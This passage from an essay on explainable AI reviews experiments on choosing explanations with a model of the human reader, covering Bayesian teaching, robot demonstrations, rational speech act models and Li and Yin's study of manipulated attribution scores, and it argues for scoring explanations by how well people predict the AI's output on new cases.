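
The choice of examples contributed little to the improvement. The maps alone made people notice more mistakes, and they were made with the classifier itself as the only "reader". Well-chosen examples led to better predictions than the evenly spread ones when the classifier was right, but made no significant difference when it was wrong. Overall, people who saw examples predicted no better than people who saw none.

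The reader model greatly overestimated how often people would reach the classifier's answer when the classifier was wrong. Every chosen set scored above 0.8, which meant a predicted rate of at least 80%, but people reached that answer only 44% of the time, even with the maps. The likely reason is that the model scored each picture only by its fit with the examples and left out what people already expected. A person who can see that a picture shows a barn is unlikely to change her mind because of two photographs of flagpoles. The same team later included this prior expectation in its theory of saliency maps.

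Examples were more useful when the classifier was right and people didn't know the categories well, as with two breeds of terrier. This suggests choosing examples separately for each reader. *I-CEE* (2023) criticises Bayesian teaching for ignoring differences in expertise, and instead picks images that each user is likely to label confidently but wrongly.

Folke and colleagues applied Bayesian teaching to an AI that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Their participants were a medical student and seven radiology residents. With each X-ray, they saw four past cases: a collapsed lung the AI had found, one it had missed, a healthy lung it had correctly cleared and one it had wrongly flagged. To model the reader, the researchers trained a copy of the AI's final decision step on those four cases alone. They kept only sets of cases for which this copy gave the AI's answer a probability within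 one in a million of 1.

Participants correctly predicted the AI's answer on 6 of 8 X-rays on average, although the AI was wrong about half of them. Their predictions followed the AI's answers even after the researchers allowed for participants' own diagnoses. But nobody made predictions without an explanation, so we don't know how much the examples helped. Participants also saw a map of the probability of a collapsed lung that the AI assigned to each point. The AI diagnoses a collapsed lung if enough points have a high probability, so participants could have worked out much of the answer from the map.

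In another task, participants saw the AI's diagnosis and decided whether to certify the AI for similar images. They certified it in 46 of 64 cases where it was right and in 25 of 64 where it was wrong. Examples did not reliably change these decisions, which mostly depended on whether the participant agreed with the diagnosis.

### A car that chooses its demonstrations

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, tried a similar method with a simulated self-driving car. Passengers want to know what such a car will do next, and they learn this by watching it drive. A cautious car and an aggressive one behave alike on an empty road, so an observer learns much more from seeing the car speed up to merge ahead of another car.

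The car's driving style is a set of weights, θ, on things like its distance from other cars, changes in speed and progress towards its goal. The observer model starts with a prior over possible weights and updates it after each demonstration:

P(θ | demonstrations) ∝ P(θ) × P(demonstration 1 | θ) × P(demonstration 2 | θ) × …

The program then picks the traffic situations that do most to raise the probability of the car's true weights.

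How much an observer learns from a demonstration depends on how carefully they watch. A perfect observer would rule out any weights under which the car could have driven even slightly better, and learned the car's weights from one demonstration. Real people can't make such fine distinctions, so the researchers also tried five less exact observers. The most successful kept any weights whose ideal path stayed physically close to the car's actual path.

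The researchers tested the demonstrations by asking people to pick the car's path from four options in each of six new situations. They scored each answer by the person's confidence, as a positive number if the answer was right and a negative number if it was wrong. People scored higher after seeing the demonstrations chosen for the most successful inexact observer than after seeing the one demonstration chosen for the perfect observer (p = 0.025). But demonstrations chosen for most of the other inexact observers were hardly better than the one for the perfect observer, and even the best set didn't significantly beat eight demonstrations in random traffic (p = 0.23).

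Huang and colleagues then found that people who had seen the car merge ahead of others, but never behind them, expected it always to merge ahead. These people did worse on the missing manoeuvre than people who had seen no merging at all. None of the modelled observers would have behaved this way. When the researchers added demonstrations to cover every manoeuvre, the chosen set did beat random driving (p = 0.049), while random demonstrations with the same coverage did not (p = 0.159).

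This is weak evidence for the method. The researchers used the same data to pick the best of five observers and to compare it with the perfect one, and a p-value of 0.049 would not remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The failure is more informative, because a one-sided selection of demonstrations misled people even though each one was a true example of how the car drives.

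### Why did the bank mention that?

In all these models, the reader treats the explanation as evidence without wondering why the explainer chose it. People do wonder about this when they talk to each other. Rational speech act (RSA) models represent such reasoning in three steps, where w is a possible state of the world and u is what the speaker says:

literal listener: L₀(w | u) ∝ P(w) if u is true in w, and 0 otherwise

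speaker: S(u | w) ∝ L₀(w | u) P(u)

pragmatic listener: L₁(w | u) ∝ S(u | w) P(w)

Suppose our applicant knows that the bank refused her either for her unemployment alone or for both her unemployment and her age. She thinks these equally likely, and the bank will give her only one reason. "Your age" is true only if both mattered, so a literal listener who heard it would know that both did. A literal listener who heard "no job" would still think the two possibilities equally likely, because that reason is true either way.

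If the applicant's age and unemployment both mattered, a helpful speaker would say "your age" two thirds of the time and "no job" one third of the time. If only her unemployment mattered, the speaker would have to say "no job". So when the bank says "no job", the applicant compares a probability of 1 with 1/3 and concludes with 75% confidence that her age played no part.

The bank has not mentioned her age. She has inferred this from the omission, which is justified only if the bank chooses its reasons in this way. If a program always prints the feature with the highest score, and that feature is her unemployment in both cases, her estimate should stay at 50%.

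People draw even subtler conclusions from one another's explanations. In an example from Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg's *Inference From Explanation*, your flatmate Suzy took two exams, one in a subject she knows well and one in a subject she doesn't. She says she got into medical school because she passed anatomy. If she had to pass both exams, you would probably guess that anatomy was her weak subject. People tend to cite the unlikely event when an outcome required both events, and the likely one when either would have been enough. A listener who knows this, and knows whether both events were required, can infer which one was unlikely.

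Kirfel and colleagues tested this with animations, in some of which two billiard balls had to get past barriers that blocked them either 20% or 80% of the time. In their second experiment, 143 people first chose explanations themselves. They cited the unlikely event 87% of the time when both events were necessary and 33% of the time when either was enough. Participants then heard somebody else cite the unlikely event, and judged which situation that person had seen. If the two situations are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives:

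P(both necessary) = 0.87 × 0.5 / (0.87 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.5) = 0.725

On a scale from 0 to 100, people's average answer was 74. The fit was worse when the explanation cited the likely event, where people's average was 27 but the same calculation gives 16. (Kirfel and colleagues print 27.5, which doesn't follow from their figures.) People evidently make these inferences, though not always as strongly as the rule implies. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) reproduces the general pattern with a pragmatic listener.

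The participants also seem to have asked themselves what they would have said. Those whose own explanations followed the usual pattern drew stronger conclusions than those who always cited the same kind of event. This resembles the theory of saliency maps, in which readers compare the AI's map with the one they would have drawn.

If people read an AI's explanations in the same way, they will often infer too much. Most loan applicants have jobs, so unemployment is an unusual fact to give as the reason in a refusal letter. An applicant who receives such a letter might infer that the refusal also required something else, such as the size of the loan. But an attribution method isn't selecting facts to suggest this.

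It's unclear how far people interpret messages from machines pragmatically. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) cites an experiment in which people interpreted the same ambiguous message less pragmatically when they thought it came from ChatGPT rather than a person, although they rated ChatGPT as highly capable.

In one study, 114 people watched 24 changing numbers from four drones and clicked on any that became critical. A voice assistant either announced each problem in full ("drone 3, battery low") or used an RSA model of what the listener already knew to shorten the alerts. If a briefing had led the listener to expect trouble with drone 3's battery, the second assistant might say only "battery low" and use the time saved to mention another problem. People understood the shortened alerts almost as reliably as the full ones, and they noticed more critical numbers when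 using the second assistant.

That is encouraging, but the assistants also differed in which problems they mentioned and in what order, so shorter wording may not explain the whole benefit. The model had predicted that well-briefed listeners would gain most, but the largest gain came when people had been told about few of the problems. An alert is also simpler than an explanation, because it reports a fact that the listener can check on the screen rather than why an AI gave an output.

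### Describing a bird to someone who can't see it

Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, used RSA to explain image classifiers. They trained one network, the speaker, to describe a picture in short claims such as "yellow belly". Another network, the listener, guessed the classifier's label from the description alone. The training favoured descriptions with a high value of:

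share of claims that are true of the picture + α × probability that the listener guesses the label

(True claims about what a picture lacks counted for less.) If α is 0, the speaker ignores the listener. Raising it to 0.2 made a large difference to the listener's accuracy:

| Pictures | α = 0 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (200 species) | 13% | 53% |
| Everyday objects (300 kinds) | 34% | 67% |
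| Chest X-rays (2 labels) | 85% | 99% |

The researchers then asked 40 people to identify five species of bird from the descriptions. People also did better overall when the speaker had taken a listener into account, but they interpreted the descriptions differently from the network. The network always identified the American goldfinch correctly, but people did so 52% of the time. Another version of the speaker favoured colours, patterns and the head over beaks, tails and body shape, features that laypeople may find hard to judge. It mentioned the goldfinch's black wings and forehead, and people's accuracy rose to 79%. But the beak was a useful clue for Wilson's warbler, and accuracy for that species fell from 60% to 36%. Each figure is based on only about 32 answers, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

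A more basic problem is that the claims only have to be true of the picture. A description could mention a goldfinch's black wings even if the classifier had recognised the bird by the thistle it was sitting on. Teneggi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest restricting the claims to features that demonstrably affect the classifier's output.

The speaker's descriptions of different birds of the same species also became more alike, perhaps because a fixed description for each label makes the listener's job easier. Such a description works like a code name, revealing the label without helping anyone predict how the classifier would label another bird.

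### Persuasion without information

A designer who can search for explanations that lead people to the truth can use the same search to find ones that mislead them. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations from persuasive ones and warns that optimising explanations for human approval could build people's cognitive biases into the explanations.

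Li and Yin (2024) demonstrated the danger of modelling the reader in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They recorded how 272 people made decisions with help from an AI and its feature scores. The tasks were to judge whether somebody earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether a text was biased or toxic. They trained a small neural network to predict these decisions from the case, the AI's recommendation and the scores, and it was right 65% to 79% of the time.

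Li and Yin then started with random scores and adjusted them until the network predicted the decision they wanted. The only constraint was that the sum of the scores had to favour the same side as the AI's recommendation. The procedure never used the AI's reasons for its recommendation, so the scores contained no information about them.

In one test, the targets were deliberately unfair. For example, the scores were meant to make people judge that men earned more than $50,000 and women didn't, or that black defendants would reoffend and white ones wouldn't. In three of the four tasks, people's decisions were significantly less fair on at least one of two measures than with ordinary LIME or SHAP scores. In another test, the targets came from a method that combined human and AI judgements and was usually more accurate than either. People's decisions then became more accurate in three of the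 four tasks.

People did not rate the manipulated explanations as significantly less transparent, useful or trustworthy than the ordinary ones in either test. Nobody asked them directly whether the scores looked suspicious, but satisfaction ratings would not have protected them from the manipulation.

The beneficial manipulation is in some ways the more troubling result for explainable AI, because explanations that had nothing to do with how the AI worked helped people make better decisions. In an experiment that measured only people's accuracy, those explanations would have appeared successful.

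A well-meaning designer could also distort the AI's reasons. Suppose the bank's model gives equal weight to unemployment and age, but customers tend to overestimate the weight of unemployment. The chart that leads them to the most accurate beliefs might then exaggerate the bar for age, much as Schuff and colleagues adjusted the colours of words. That chart would mislead an auditor who read the bars literally.

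### Aiming at new cases

The natural reply is that these designers chose the wrong target. An explanation shouldn't score well for making people agree with the AI, like it or guess the output in front of them. It should score well if it helps them predict what the AI actually does with other inputs:

score(e) = average over new inputs x′ of P(reader predicts f(x′) | x′, e)

Here f(x′) is the AI's measured output. Suppose the bank's model refuses applicants only if they are under 26 and have no job. "You have no job" and "you are under 26 and have no job" would both convince our applicant that she was refused. But a reader of the shorter explanation would wrongly expect the bank to refuse an unemployed 40-year-old, so the longer one scores higher. A code name for the output would get no points on other files, and Li and Yin's invented scores would get points only by luck.

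In the experiments on choosing explanations described here, only Huang and colleagues tested people on new cases. In the other experiments, people predicted the output being explained or made a decision of their own.

This target is much better, but the objection still applies because somebody has to choose the new cases. A bank with something to hide could leave out the ones that would reveal it, such as applicants with a car but no job.

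The target also rewards correct predictions even when the reasons behind them are wrong. The chart that exaggerates age to offset a customer's habit would score well because it leads her to the right predictions. That may be acceptable for a passenger who only wants to know when the car will brake, but not for an applicant who wants to appeal a refusal and needs to know the actual reasons for it.

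Finally, the score is only as accurate as the reader model that calculates it. A search through millions of candidates will tend to find the ones that the model overrates. The chosen examples of barns and flagpoles scored above 0.8 with the simulated reader but much lower with people, and the goldfinch description that always worked with the network failed with people nearly half the time. Relying on any single simulated reader may also be a mistake, since Karvonen and colleagues' explanations helped weak machine readers but hurt strong ones.

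Designers can limit the damage by using the reader model only to select from faithful explanations, not to rewrite them. For tables, the model could be something like the simulated readers of Rawshan and colleagues. The restriction would rule out Li and Yin's invented scores and the exaggerated bar for age. It would not have prevented the one-sided selection of driving demonstrations, so designers would still have to test the selected explanations on new people and new cases, but they would not have to test all the others.
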